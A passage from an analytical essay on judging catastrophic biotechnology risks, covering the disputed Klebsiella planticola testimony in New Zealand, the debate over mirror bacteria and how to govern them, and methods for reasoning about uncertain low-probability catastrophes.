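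That conclusion doesn't extend to organisms designed to cause harm, because the researchers were trying to do ordinary biology. It also doesn't cover organisms meant for outdoor use. The National Academies listed deliberate release into the environment as an open safety question. Half a century after Asilomar, Marken makes a similar criticism in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*. Marken, who helped run the discussions of such organisms at an anniversary meeting, argues that much of the thinking that came out of the 1975 meeting equated physical containment with safety. Physical containment isn't an option for a living product that farmers spread on their fields.

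### The *Klebsiella* experiment

A later alarm concerned an altered form of *Klebsiella planticola*, a bacterium found in soil and around plant roots. In the late 1980s researchers modified it to turn crop residues into alcohol. Farmers could then have used the leftover sludge, with the bacteria still in it, as fertiliser.

Holmes, Ingham and colleagues (1999), in *Effects of Klebsiella planticola SDF20 on soil biota and wheat growth*, tested the bacterium in pots of sandy soil, half of them planted with wheat. The wheat died in soil with the engineered strain but survived in soil with its parent strain. The pots where the plants died also had more of the tiny worms that feed on bacteria and fungi. The researchers saw no effect on the activity of the soil's own bacteria and fungi, and neither strain changed the worm population in pots without plants. They concluded that the engineered strain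 could persist in some soils long enough to affect the life there. They wrote that how far this would happen outdoors needed further investigation.

This result was useful. If a proposed fertiliser ingredient had killed wheat in a pot, a regulator would have good reason to ask for more tests before anyone put it on a field.

### The claim before the Royal Commission

In February 2001 Elaine Ingham of Oregon State University, who had supervised the work, testified by video link to New Zealand's Royal Commission on Genetic Modification as a witness for the Green Party. The New Zealand Herald ran the story under the headline *GM bug 'could end all life'*. Ingham said that all the wheat had "turned into slime" after seven days. She also said that the US Environmental Protection Agency had already approved field trials when her team discovered the effect, and that a single release would probably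 have spread the bacterium around the world. She told the commissioners that the trial would likely have destroyed land plants.

The scientists Walter, Berridge and Tribe replied in *Evidence in Rebuttal*, which compared Ingham's testimony with the published paper. Her conclusion, like scenarios that start with a laboratory accident, depended on a chain of steps, and the experiment had tested only the beginning of that chain.

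| Step in the claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The engineered strain kills wheat | Measured, with one variety of wheat in one type of sandy soil |
| It does so by producing alcohol | Inferred. The measured alcohol was about 500 times below the level that affects plant growth |
| It would persist outdoors | Inferred. Its numbers in the pots fell about a millionfold in eight weeks |
| It would spread around the world | Inferred. The experiment did not test spread |
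| It would kill all land plants | Inferred from wheat |

Ingham based the last two steps on the claim that the parent species lives on the roots of every plant anyone has examined. Walter and colleagues answered that a bacterial species contains many strains adapted to different places, so one strain need not thrive wherever the species does. They thought the engineered strain would do particularly badly because a defect made it depend on outside supplies of an essential nutrient. They also pointed to natural strains of the same species that produce alcohol, including one isolated from red deer, and said that nobody had observed any harm from them.

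Some of Walter and colleagues' other points are weaker. They suggested that the number of bacteria added to the soil might have killed the wheat, since the experiment had not included an unaltered natural strain for comparison. But plants given the same number of the parent strain lived, so numbers alone are a poor explanation. The missing comparison does matter, because without it nobody can tell whether the engineered strain was any worse for wheat than the alcohol-producing strains already in nature. Walter and colleagues also extrapolated from eight weeks of falling numbers that the bacterium would disappear after about 20 weeks, which is plausible but also goes beyond the data. None of these arguments was based on an outdoor test.

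### The corrections

The rebuttal came from one side of a political dispute. *GE parties fight to finish* (Beston, 2001) describes the Life Sciences Network as an umbrella group of industry and scientists who support genetic engineering. The network wanted to refute Ingham's evidence, and its director had made inquiries for the rebuttal. Greenpeace complained that the network was using the opportunity to present evidence that nobody could challenge. The most credible points in the rebuttal are therefore those that outsiders could check.

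Ingham had cited a 1999 paper on pages 394 to 399 of a journal whose volume for that year has only 273 pages. When asked, she said that the reference was an error and that her former student was still working on the paper. She then cited the published pot experiment instead and maintained that it fully supported her testimony. That paper reports that the wheat died, but according to Walter and colleagues it does not address the loss of all land plants.

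The other was the supposed approval. Walter and colleagues found no application for a field trial of the bacterium in the American databases they searched, and officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the US Department of Agriculture told them they had no record of approving one. The EPA had, however, helped to pay for the pot experiment and reviewed the paper before publication.

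The Green Party withdrew the essential parts of the evidence soon afterwards and accepted that Ingham's assertions went beyond the published literature. The Royal Commission on Genetic Modification rejected the remaining evidence in its *Report* (2001): "We do not give any credence to Dr Ingham's evidence."

Ingham (2001), in *Dr. Elaine Ingham's Testimony (Executive Summary) before the (New Zealand) Royal Commission*, also objected that regulators were testing living organisms as though they were chemical pesticides. She told the commissioners that the initial tests used ducks, fish and water fleas but no plants. If she was right, omitting plants was a real gap in testing a product intended for farmland, whether or not the bacterium would have caused a catastrophe there.

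The commission's report also describes a warning that researchers did follow up in the field. In 1999 two studies found that the caterpillars of monarch butterflies and related species survived less well on leaves dusted with pollen from maize engineered to produce an insecticide. The Environmental Protection Agency decided that it couldn't judge the risk without field data, and asked for some. The data showed that the pollen reached potentially harmful densities only within five metres of a maize field, and rarely even there, and that in most of the region the butterflies were not breeding when the maize shed its pollen. The laboratory finding was correct, but it didn't account for how much pollen caterpillars would encounter in the wild. *Klebsiella* raised a similar question about exposure outside the laboratory, but the published experiments were done only in pots.

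### Whether warnings are usually exaggerated

Of these alarms about engineered organisms, the *Klebsiella* claim can fairly be called exaggerated, but the 1974 letter fits that description less well. In it, Berg's group said that it didn't know how large the danger was and asked for time to find out. Reassuring results came four years later, but they don't show that the group was wrong to call the danger unknown in 1974.

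This difference was visible before anyone knew how either case would turn out. A reader in 2001 could have compared the testimony with the paper and seen how many untested steps separated killing wheat in a pot from killing all land plants. Readers can check a new warning the same way, which is more informative than relying on the general reputation of warnings.

Two cases are also far too few for a base rate. If 78% of such warnings were correct, there would still be a 5% chance that two chosen at random would both be wrong. These two were not chosen at random, since people remember them largely because nothing happened. A fair record would include warnings that proved right and harm that arrived without effective warning. The Australian brushtail possum was not engineered, but it is an example of the harm that a list of false alarms leaves out. Settlers brought it to New Zealand in the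 1850s to start a fur trade. The commission heard evidence that by 2001 there were 70 to 90 million possums across 95% of the country, and that control and damage together cost up to $100 million a year.

### What survivors can observe

Survivorship bias is a more radical objection to using the record of past warnings at all. If a warning of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to count it, so people who look back will find that every such warning was wrong, however well founded some were. The same bias complicates estimates of natural risk based on humanity's long survival.

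The objection is sound, but it applies only to outcomes that leave no witnesses. People would have survived an infected laboratory worker, a regional crop failure or even a pandemic that killed a billion, and they would have recorded it. If recombinant bacteria could kill everyone, they would probably have caused smaller disasters first. The absence of such disasters is evidence against that danger, and survivorship bias does little to weaken that evidence. There is no similar evidence about the engineered *Klebsiella* strain because, as far as the record shows, nobody ever released it. The survival of the world's plants therefore doesn't show what the strain would have done.

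Caution may also have prevented the harm that people feared. People sometimes cite the Asilomar conference as a success of this kind, according to *New report* (2015), in which MIRI, an institute that studies risks from AI, introduced a history of the conference by the researcher Katja Grace. That is true only if the experiments were dangerous enough for the precautions to matter, and the years of work under relaxed rules suggest that most were not. The pause may have prevented an accident in the few kinds of experiment it covered, but there is no evidence that it did. Ingham likewise told the commissioners that her team had stopped the *Klebsiella* trial, but this is hard to believe because neither agency had any record of approving one.

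The precautions of the 1970s are easier to defend as a way to learn about the risks. Researchers began under strict containment and loosened the rules as evidence came in. This approach requires an organism to study, and mirror bacteria do not yet exist, which is one reason they are harder to test.

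## Mirror bacteria: judging an organism that does not exist

An estimate of the danger from an altered influenza virus can start with past pandemics and laboratory infections. Mirror bacteria have no such record because nobody has ever made them. Adamala and colleagues nevertheless recommended against creating them in December 2024. They gave no probability of a catastrophe, but argued that the possible harm was so severe, and the likely benefit so small, that making them could not be justified.

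### A recommendation without a probability

Adamala and colleagues describe a worst case in which a mirror bacterium spreads through many ecosystems like an invasive species and lethally infects a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including people. They write that they "cannot rule out" this scenario. Taken alone, that is a weak claim, because it would be true whether the chance were one in ten or one in ten million.

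They got from there to a firm recommendation by comparing the harm with the benefits. Mirror-image molecules may make good drugs, but chemists can produce them without mirror bacteria, so the bacteria would add little. When the possible loss is enormous and the gain is small, people can decide against going ahead without knowing the probability at all precisely. If L is the loss in a catastrophe and B is the benefit that only mirror bacteria could provide, creating them is worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe is below

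B / L

Suppose, for illustration, that mirror bacteria would save 100,000 lives by making drugs cheaper, and that a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people. Expected deaths would then be fewer than the lives saved only if the probability of catastrophe were below 1 in 80,000. Adamala and colleagues published no such calculation, but their reasoning has the same form. They recommend against creating mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build one.

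This reasoning could condemn almost any new technology for which somebody can imagine a route to disaster. Zhu (2025), whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror-image molecules, raised this objection in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* He argued that if such a distant possibility justified halting basic research, it would also justify precautionary rules against all sorts of dangers in chemistry, physics and computer science. To answer him, Adamala and colleagues need better grounds for this fear than for others that nobody can rule out. They offer a series of claims about what a mirror bacterium would do, some with stronger evidence than others.

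### From handedness to irreversible harm

| Claim | Main support | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Immune systems would respond weakly | Tests on mirror-image proteins | Chemistry for single molecules, inference for a whole bacterium |
| Mirror bacteria would have fewer natural enemies | Natural viruses and predators have evolved to attack cells of ordinary handedness | Chemistry for viruses, inference for predators |
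| They would persist outside the body | Fewer enemies should mean fewer deaths | Inference |
| They would spread through many ecosystems | The history of invasive species | Analogy |
| The harm would be irreversible | Nobody could apply countermeasures across the whole planet | Inference |

The first claim has the best evidence. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and a reversed molecule has a different shape. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune systems use to identify invaders, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Drug developers value mirror molecules for the same reason. In Undark's *Reflecting on the Risks of 'Mirror Life'* (2025), one of the 38 co-authors, who develops such drugs, describes asking whether the principle that hides a single protein from the immune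 system could make a whole bacterium uniquely dangerous if "scaled up". But a bacterium contains many different molecules and multiplies, so experiments on isolated proteins test only part of the claim.

Adamala and colleagues make the second claim more confidently about viruses than about predators or antibiotics. They say that mirror bacteria *would* resist the natural viruses that infect bacteria. A virus reproduces using its host's molecular machinery, and reversed machinery could not process the virus's genes. Adamala and colleagues say only that mirror bacteria *may* resist many predators and most of the antibiotics that competing microbes produce.

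Mirror bacteria would persist only if these advantages outweighed the disadvantages. Adamala and colleagues acknowledge that reversed handedness would also make some food harder to use. They think the lower death rate might more than make up for this in some environments, but nobody has measured either effect.

The spread of mirror bacteria has been compared to that of an invasive species with few natural predators. Rabbits, one such species, overran Australia, but only after earlier introductions there had failed to spread. The analogy makes it plausible that an organism could spread across a continent, but it can't be used to predict which organisms will.

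Of the claims about mirror bacteria, the claim that their spread would be irreversible depends least on handedness. Any microbe living in soils and seas around the world would probably be impossible to eradicate, since eradication has worked mainly on small, isolated populations. Adamala and colleagues concluded that countermeasures such as new antibiotics and resistant crops could protect only a fraction of what was at risk.

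If each of the five claims had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all were true would be about 3%. At 10% each, it would be 1 in 100,000. No published evidence favours either set of numbers. It would also be unsafe to estimate the claims separately and multiply them, because the first three depend on the same mismatch in handedness. If human defences were found to fail against mirror bacteria, for example, the defences of other animals would be more likely to fail too.

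Adamala and colleagues argue that even a mirror bacterium that infected few species and invaded only some ecosystems could do unprecedented damage. They describe death on a vast scale but don't say that humanity would die out. The usual reasons for expecting survivors of a pandemic apply only partly here. Remote communities can escape a disease that spreads from person to person, but an organism established in the environment could expose people repeatedly, wherever they lived. If it also killed crops, people who avoided infection could still starve. These dangers make extinction or permanent collapse easier to imagine than with influenza, but they would arise only if the organism had already spread.

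### Whether immune defences would fail

Many biologists first object that reversing harmless bacteria would not make them dangerous. Bacteria that cause disease have specialised equipment for evading defences and attacking tissue, and much of it would not work on a host of the opposite handedness. Jack Szostak, one of the 38 authors, recalls in *The story of mirror life* (2025) his own initial reaction that "to be a pathogen is a highly evolved state". He and his colleagues dropped the objection because a bacterium needs less equipment to evade defences that don't detect it. Bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin or the lining of the gut, and in healthy animals the immune system clears them. If it couldn't clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed the host.

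The danger then depends on how much of the immune system would still work. The American Association of Immunologists' news service (AAI, 2025) reports a critique by David Perrin, a chemist at the University of British Columbia. Perrin thought the *Science* article gave readers an inflated view of the danger, although he found the accompanying 299-page technical report more reasoned. In his view, the article said too little about the immune system's ability to respond, how complicated it is for a microbe to cause disease, and the many drugs available.

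Several findings support Perrin on the first point. The technical report itself predicted that some defences would be less sensitive to handedness, and it left open whether the immune cells that swallow bacteria could take in and kill mirror ones. *Mirror Image Biology* (Kamat, 2025), a set of slides for a September 2025 workshop, likewise separated defences that would have difficulty with mirror components from others that should remain effective but might be slower. Zhu adds that the sugars on the surface of bacteria are less uniform in handedness than proteins or DNA. A whole mirror bacterium might therefore provoke a stronger response than the isolated proteins in the experiments did.

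Some ordinary bacteria carry amino acids of the reversed kind in their outer layers, and animals can make antibodies against them. The microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall conclude from this, in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (2026), that mammals would not be "completely defenseless" against mirror bacteria. But they expect an important part of the antibody response to fail against mirror proteins, and they think it unwise to rely on what remains.

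In an interview, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked James Smith, another co-author, how mirror life would differ from a new virus. He drew a comparison with David Vetter, the "Bubble Boy" of the 1970s, who was born without a working immune system. Vetter's case shows how dangerous ordinary microbes are to someone with no defences, but not how close a healthy person exposed to mirror bacteria would be to that condition. Smith conceded that parts of the immune system might still work.

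The critics' arguments make total immune failure seem less likely, but a partial failure could still be lethal. As for Perrin's point about drugs, effective ones could save many patients and so make human extinction less likely, but doctors can't treat wild plants and insects. Researchers could learn more about immune responses without creating a mirror organism. Adamala and colleagues recommend studying how mirror molecules interact with the immune system, and participants in the September workshop suggested testing agreed components in animals or in small laboratory-grown tissues.

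### The workshop of September 2025

The two-day workshop in Washington had 26 presentations. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the published proceedings, attributes each point to a named speaker and says that none represents a consensus. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit, requested the meeting. Eleven of the *Science* article's authors sit on the fund's advisory committee, so the request for scrutiny came partly from the people who had raised the alarm.

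One participant, Karl Thompson, said that significant evidence needed to assess the threat was lacking, and that views differed on how self-replicating mirror cells would behave in nature. Andrew Ellington noted that opinions on the immune response varied widely. James Wagstaff called for a research agenda to narrow the gap between the experts' assessments. Romy Chakraborty thought it was too early to identify ways to reduce the risk.

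The participants' open questions cover most of the 2024 argument. They asked whether mirror organisms could survive in natural environments, how they would compete for food, how they might evolve and whether predators could eat them. Some of those who raised the question about predators, including Kevin Esvelt and Vaughn Cooper, had co-written the *Science* article, so they evidently regarded this part of their own case as unsettled.

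Two speakers, Lynn Rothschild and Nicholas Adams, also raised survivorship bias. They pointed out that biologists' knowledge of survival comes from organisms that exist today, whereas the fossil record contains many that failed. Someone who imagines a mirror version of a thriving modern bacterium may therefore expect it to thrive too, even though the modern bacterium's ancestors adapted to a world that matched their handedness and the mirror version would have to live in one that didn't match its own.

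The absence of mirror bacteria from nature may not mean that they can't survive there. Imperiale and Casadevall note that mirror life is very unlikely to have evolved from known life, so it may simply never have started. They also consider the possibility, which Zhu calls intriguing, that mirror microbes already exist and nobody has noticed. Biologists can't grow an estimated 99% of microbes with current techniques. If some of these turned out to be mirror organisms, the rest of life would apparently have been coping with them, and a new one would be less alarming. Imperiale and Casadevall stress that they have no evidence for this and that the consensus is against it. Researchers could look for evidence in natural samples without building a mirror organism.

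Adams suggested that natural barriers might limit progress towards making a self-replicating mirror organism. This is a reason to doubt that anyone will succeed soon, but it isn't evidence about how dangerous the organism would be. Adamala and colleagues put the capability at least a decade away, and RAND cites expert estimates that it could arrive within the next few decades. Zhu describes it as well beyond present-day science. To estimate the risk over the rest of this century, an analyst would have to multiply the probability that someone creates mirror bacteria by the probability that the bacteria then cause a catastrophe. These dates help estimate only the first probability, and forecasters who have taken up the subject have so far answered questions about policy instead.

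### A hypothetical mirror microbe

The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) is a consensus report, so the whole committee agreed to its conclusions. The committee examined eight cases, the last of which is a hypothetical mirror version of a marine bacterium, intended to absorb carbon dioxide.

The committee was less worried than Adamala and colleagues. It wrote that concerns about infection and immune evasion "remain hypothetical", and that claims about persistence or uncontrolled spread are speculative. Any mirror cell would probably face strong constraints outside controlled settings, partly because it could not use much of the food that natural organisms depend on. The hypothetical organism considered here would also need sunlight and prefer the sea, which might make it a poor pathogen. The committee concluded that the main issue was "uncertainty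 rather than demonstrated hazard" and recommended cautious, staged research.

The lack of a demonstrated hazard is almost no evidence that mirror bacteria would be safe, because nobody can demonstrate a hazard from an organism that doesn't exist. The committee acknowledged that testing whether mirror organisms would have fewer natural enemies would take a complete, working mirror system. A British expert meeting in January 2025 similarly concluded that people will not understand many of the risks unless mirror life comes into being, according to meeting notes quoted in *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*.

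The comments on food have more substance because they give a reason to expect slow growth, but experts disagree even on this point. Yasmine Belkaid, president of the Institut Pasteur and another of the 38 authors, told AAI that one of their most important findings was that mirror bacteria would have more usable nutrients than people had thought. Both sides are reasoning from what is known about chemistry and natural bacteria, since no mirror organism exists to test.

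The clearest disagreement is about what would make a mirror organism dangerous. The committee held that the risk would depend mainly on the biological functions that engineers gave it, not on handedness alone. If so, a designer could make a harmless mirror bacterium by starting from a harmless one. Adamala and colleagues think reversed handedness would itself remove many of the controls that keep harmless bacteria harmless. They also considered designs that could not live outside a laboratory, but rejected these because the safeguards could fail through evolution or human error, or someone could deliberately remove them.

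Scientists once saw the same mismatch as a safety feature. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, a paper on governance, recalls the enthusiasm in *Regenesis*, a book by Ed Regis and the geneticist George Church, for mirror organisms that would be isolated from the rest of life. An organism that natural life cannot infect or degrade seemed ideal for industry. Church later joined Adamala and colleagues in arguing that nobody should make one. The chemistry had not changed, but the group had come to see that an organism isolated from its natural enemies could still do harm.

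Although the committee had doubts about the danger, it supported discussing policy on mirror life before anyone can create it. It noted that current safety rules focus on human disease and don't fully cover ecological effects. A mirror bacterium that infected no one but disrupted the oceans could be classed as low-risk under such rules.

### Useful molecules and the cost of restrictions

Many who object to the calls for a ban worry about its effect on research into mirror molecules. A drug made from reversed proteins can last longer in the body and provoke a milder immune response. Zhu reports that dozens of mirror molecules are in development against cancer, infections and other diseases, and suggests that such molecules could also be used to store data, make calorie-free sweeteners and break down plastic. A contributor to Science Media Centre Spain, who has long worked to improve public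 acceptance of genetically modified organisms, stresses the possible benefits of mirror life but urges caution about such a step into the unknown.

Experts largely agree about mirror molecules themselves. Adamala and colleagues recommended no new restrictions on research into them. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high". Participants in the British meeting also wanted a clear distinction between components and anything that can replicate. In *Mirror life* (2025), an advice note for policymakers, they warned that a ban on everything called mirror life could end useful work on medicines and materials. In *Mirror-image biomolecules*, presented at an immunology conference in April 2026, Kay described the promise of mirror drugs but warned that technology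 that made mirror cells possible could create major safety risks.

In *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025) complained that Adamala and colleagues said little in their *Science* article about where acceptable research ends. A loose reading of the proposed ban would permit everything up to the point where making a mirror bacterium was almost trivial, while a strict reading could forbid any work that might someday help, which could include all of biochemistry. The criticism is slightly overstated, because Adamala and colleagues did propose preventing the production of certain components and named research that should continue. But much of the field falls into neither category, and a chemist working there would not know whether a project was acceptable.

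Evans and four colleagues all agree that nobody should make mirror bacteria, and two of the five also signed the *Science* article.

### Prevention, moratorium or decision points

| Proposal | What it would stop | When the limits could change |
|---|---|---|
| Adamala and colleagues | Research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and production of some components | If compelling evidence shows that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous |
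| Evans and colleagues | Research beyond an agreed barrier | After scientists and the public have reassessed the risks and benefits at that barrier |
| Zhu | Creation of harmful molecules or organisms of either handedness | Continually, as knowledge grows |
| RAND | Creation of mirror life by anyone | American restraint would hold even if other countries seemed to be pursuing mirror life |

None of these proposals depends on an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Their supporters disagree mainly about how much warning there would be before the first mirror organism was made and what would happen if someone ignored the rules.

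Evans and colleagues picture research as a slope, with basic biochemistry at the top and the release of a mirror bacterium at the bottom. They suggest five possible barriers, of which the earlier ones concern parts of cells and the later ones concern reproduction. A good barrier is one that nobody can cross without noticing and that marks a distinction people care about. They contrast a rule that permits gene editing only for "serious" disease, which is too vague to stop anyone, with the line between editing a patient's own cells and making changes that descendants inherit. They say this second line has held for 50 years, although the Chinese scientist He Jiankui crossed it, announcing the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018. Most researchers did respect it, and his violation did limited damage.

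In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a set of replies to Evans and colleagues in Issues in Science and Technology, a physical scientist at RAND argues that a single violation of the rules on mirror life might be enough to cause a catastrophe. In other dangerous fields, society can limit the harm when somebody breaks the rules, but the scientist doubts that this would be possible here. The scientist also thinks that people who want to cause a catastrophe could not do the necessary basic research themselves, and concludes that legitimate laboratories should stop far enough short of creating mirror life that nobody else could finish the work, even if this means giving up some benefits. The argument is persuasive if mirror bacteria are as dangerous as feared. If they are not, stopping that early would sacrifice useful research needlessly and make it harder to find out how dangerous they are.

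Zhu prefers adaptive governance, in which authorities keep updating risk assessments and rules as the science develops. He proposes a checkpoint at a milestone involving cells of ordinary handedness. A mirror version would be far harder to make, so he expects that regulators would still have time to write rules after that milestone and would know more by then.

RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (July 2026) rejects adaptive governance because there are few reliable early warning signs. It also rejects waiting to react, because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. RAND's researchers want to prevent anyone from creating mirror life, including American allies and well-meaning scientists, since some people may dismiss the danger or believe they can control it. They recommend that the United States engage with China, work openly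 and promise not to develop mirror life. They think secrecy or a bloc of allies alone could provoke the competition the policy is meant to avoid.

Zhu and RAND's disagreement about warning time is partly factual. Zhu's plan could work if several difficult and visible steps separate the proposed checkpoint from a mirror cell, but it could fail without anyone realising if progress in neighbouring fields quietly removed those steps. Zhu's estimate of the difficulty deserves weight because he does this work, although he declares competing interests.

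RAND's strategy adds little to the evidence on severity, because its researchers took the experts' warning seriously and treated the possibility of widespread harm as sufficient reason to plan. Imperiale and Casadevall also began with the 2024 analysis. They found that experts were already discussing the benefits and risks of making a mirror organism, but that making one would not address a significant threat to humanity and that nobody could minimise the inherent risks. They concluded that the risks "currently far outweigh the benefits". Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the recommendations of Adamala and colleagues in September 2025. There is wide support for not building mirror bacteria, but these judgements are not independent estimates, and an error in the 2024 analysis could affect all of them.

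Some of the authors argued against their own professional interests. According to American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria*, Katarzyna Adamala was one of four lead researchers on the only funded grant for mirror cells, and she and her colleagues later advised against the work. In her reply in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, she writes that the scientists who first discussed the concerns were "unable to imagine a definite way to safeguard" mirror life. Such changes of mind are good evidence of sincerity but weaker evidence about the danger, since the scientists may have been unable to imagine a safeguard because so little is known about the organism.

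### The position in late 2026

Scientists have gone further than governments in opposing mirror life. In September 2025 John Glass, a synthetic biologist and one of the 38 authors, told *Nature* that almost everyone agrees it is "a very, very bad idea". Ireland (2026) repeats the remark in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* but notes that preventing its creation is proving harder than one might think. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some of the scientists who expect mirror organisms to become possible are still pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions. Parker and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that governments had not yet set out policy responses. The UN board has called for a global forum to agree on red lines. In October the Russian news site Life.ru reported in *В «зеркальной жизни» увидели риск появления существ, способных убить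 всё живое* (2026) that *The Economist* had called for limits on the research before the technology exists.

The most recent news is that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life, as Nield (2026) reported in November in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*. *Circularly polarized luminescence* proposes a test based on the polarisation of emitted light, and cites the British meeting on the need for new screening methods. Adamala and colleagues had recommended research on detection in case prevention failed. They expect countermeasures to offer only limited or local protection, so early detection might help people contain a small release but would do much less against an organism that had already spread.

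## Uncertainty, secrecy and decisions without reliable numbers

Adamala and colleagues gave no probability of a catastrophe from mirror bacteria. Other researchers have published many such estimates for engineered pathogens, but accepting one means trusting that its author made no serious mistake.

### Mistakes in the argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

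P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true.

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. Multiplying these chances and adding the report's figure gives an overall risk of just over one in a million, about a thousand times what the report calculated. The reader's answer would hardly change if the report had calculated a risk of zero.

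The same arithmetic applies to Fouchier's estimate for the Rotterdam laboratory, which was at most 3 in 100 billion a year. Suppose a reader is 99.9% sure that his argument is sound, but would accept Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure of 1 in 10,000 if it were not. The reader should put the risk at about 1 in 10 million a year, which is more than 3,000 times Fouchier's highest estimate.

Serious flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Other flaws go unnoticed or don't lead to a retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying, though these need not affect a paper's conclusion.

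An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because physicists did not yet know about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left an important reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Five prominent papers on protein structure were retracted because a data-processing mistake had reversed the handedness of the molecules. The estimates of biological risk have similar weaknesses, including the theory used to extrapolate from small attacks and an apparent slip in Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest death toll.

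Physicists have faced this problem when assessing particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State opened, an influential analysis put the chance that it would create a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

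The argument was flawed because it relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies in space without allowing for survivorship bias. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion still held. A flaw in a safety argument removes a reason for confidence, but it doesn't show that the activity is dangerous.

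A second argument can make a conclusion more reliable if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being unsound, there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that both are. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's extrapolation from attacks and their accident chain start from different data, but both end with a guess about how often a disaster leads to extinction. The two low estimates are therefore weaker evidence that the risk is low than two fully independent ones would be.

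Some people object that this reasoning could forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. They don't cancel out for an engineered pathogen, because there is a plausible way for one to kill many people, but somebody still has to judge how likely it is to kill everyone.

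The argument for raising a report's risk estimate could also be wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that readers should accept an estimate of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that they should raise it to one in a million. The weighted average is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the original estimate.

### When uncertainty means more risk

Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite this work in support of their claim that greater uncertainty about a very unlikely catastrophe usually means a greater risk.

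Greater uncertainty about a very small probability often raises the risk that a decision-maker should use, because the true value can be much further above the best guess than below it. Suppose an analyst's best guess is one in a million, but the true risk is equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower. The decision-maker should use the average of those two possibilities, which is about 5 in a million. If the error could be a factor of 100 in either direction, the average would be about 50 in a million, even though the best guess is unchanged.

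Doubt can also lower a high estimate. Suppose a reader thinks the reasoning behind Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 has a 50% chance of being sound, and would otherwise put the risk at 1 in 1,000. Their combined estimate is about 1 in 58, slightly more than half of Ord's. In general, doubting an argument should move people towards what they would believe without it, whether that is a higher or lower risk.

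An estimate may already account for uncertainty. A superforecaster who gives an all-things-considered probability of 0.01% has, at least in principle, allowed for being wrong. Raising that figure to account for uncertainty would count the same doubt twice, unless there is reason to think the forecaster was overconfident. An analyst who deliberately chose pessimistic inputs has also made some allowance for error, so better information would be more likely to lower the estimate than to raise it.

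The formula also requires a value for P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that this is the hardest part to estimate. For the Large Hadron Collider, they supposed that society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, P(X|not A) would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought it unwise to assume so low a figure without a substantive argument. A physicist could reply that most things people fail to prove safe are safe anyway. The two sides would be disagreeing about the value of P(X|not A), which the formula can't settle.

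*Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) cites an estimate that the annual probability of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001% and 7%. The paper argues that the high upper end is itself a reason to pay attention, although policymakers may dismiss such a wide range as a sign that nobody knows anything. This argument is reasonable if researchers have tried and failed to rule out the high values. If they haven't tried, the range may be wide only because they know little, and the same reasoning could make any poorly understood risk seem urgent. In that case, the range is a better argument for studying the risk than for spending heavily to prevent it.

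### Grading the methods

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, compared the ways in which researchers estimate existential hazards. They reviewed more than 60 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard, and graded ten methods from very low to high on four criteria:

- **Rigour:** how well the method uses the limited evidence, including evidence from different fields.
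- **Uncertainty:** whether it measures uncertainty and helps people overcome bias.
- **Accessibility:** whether a small research group has the time and skill to use it.
- **Utility:** whether the results are credible and help people choose policies.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract arguments, such as inferring humanity's future from our place in its history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
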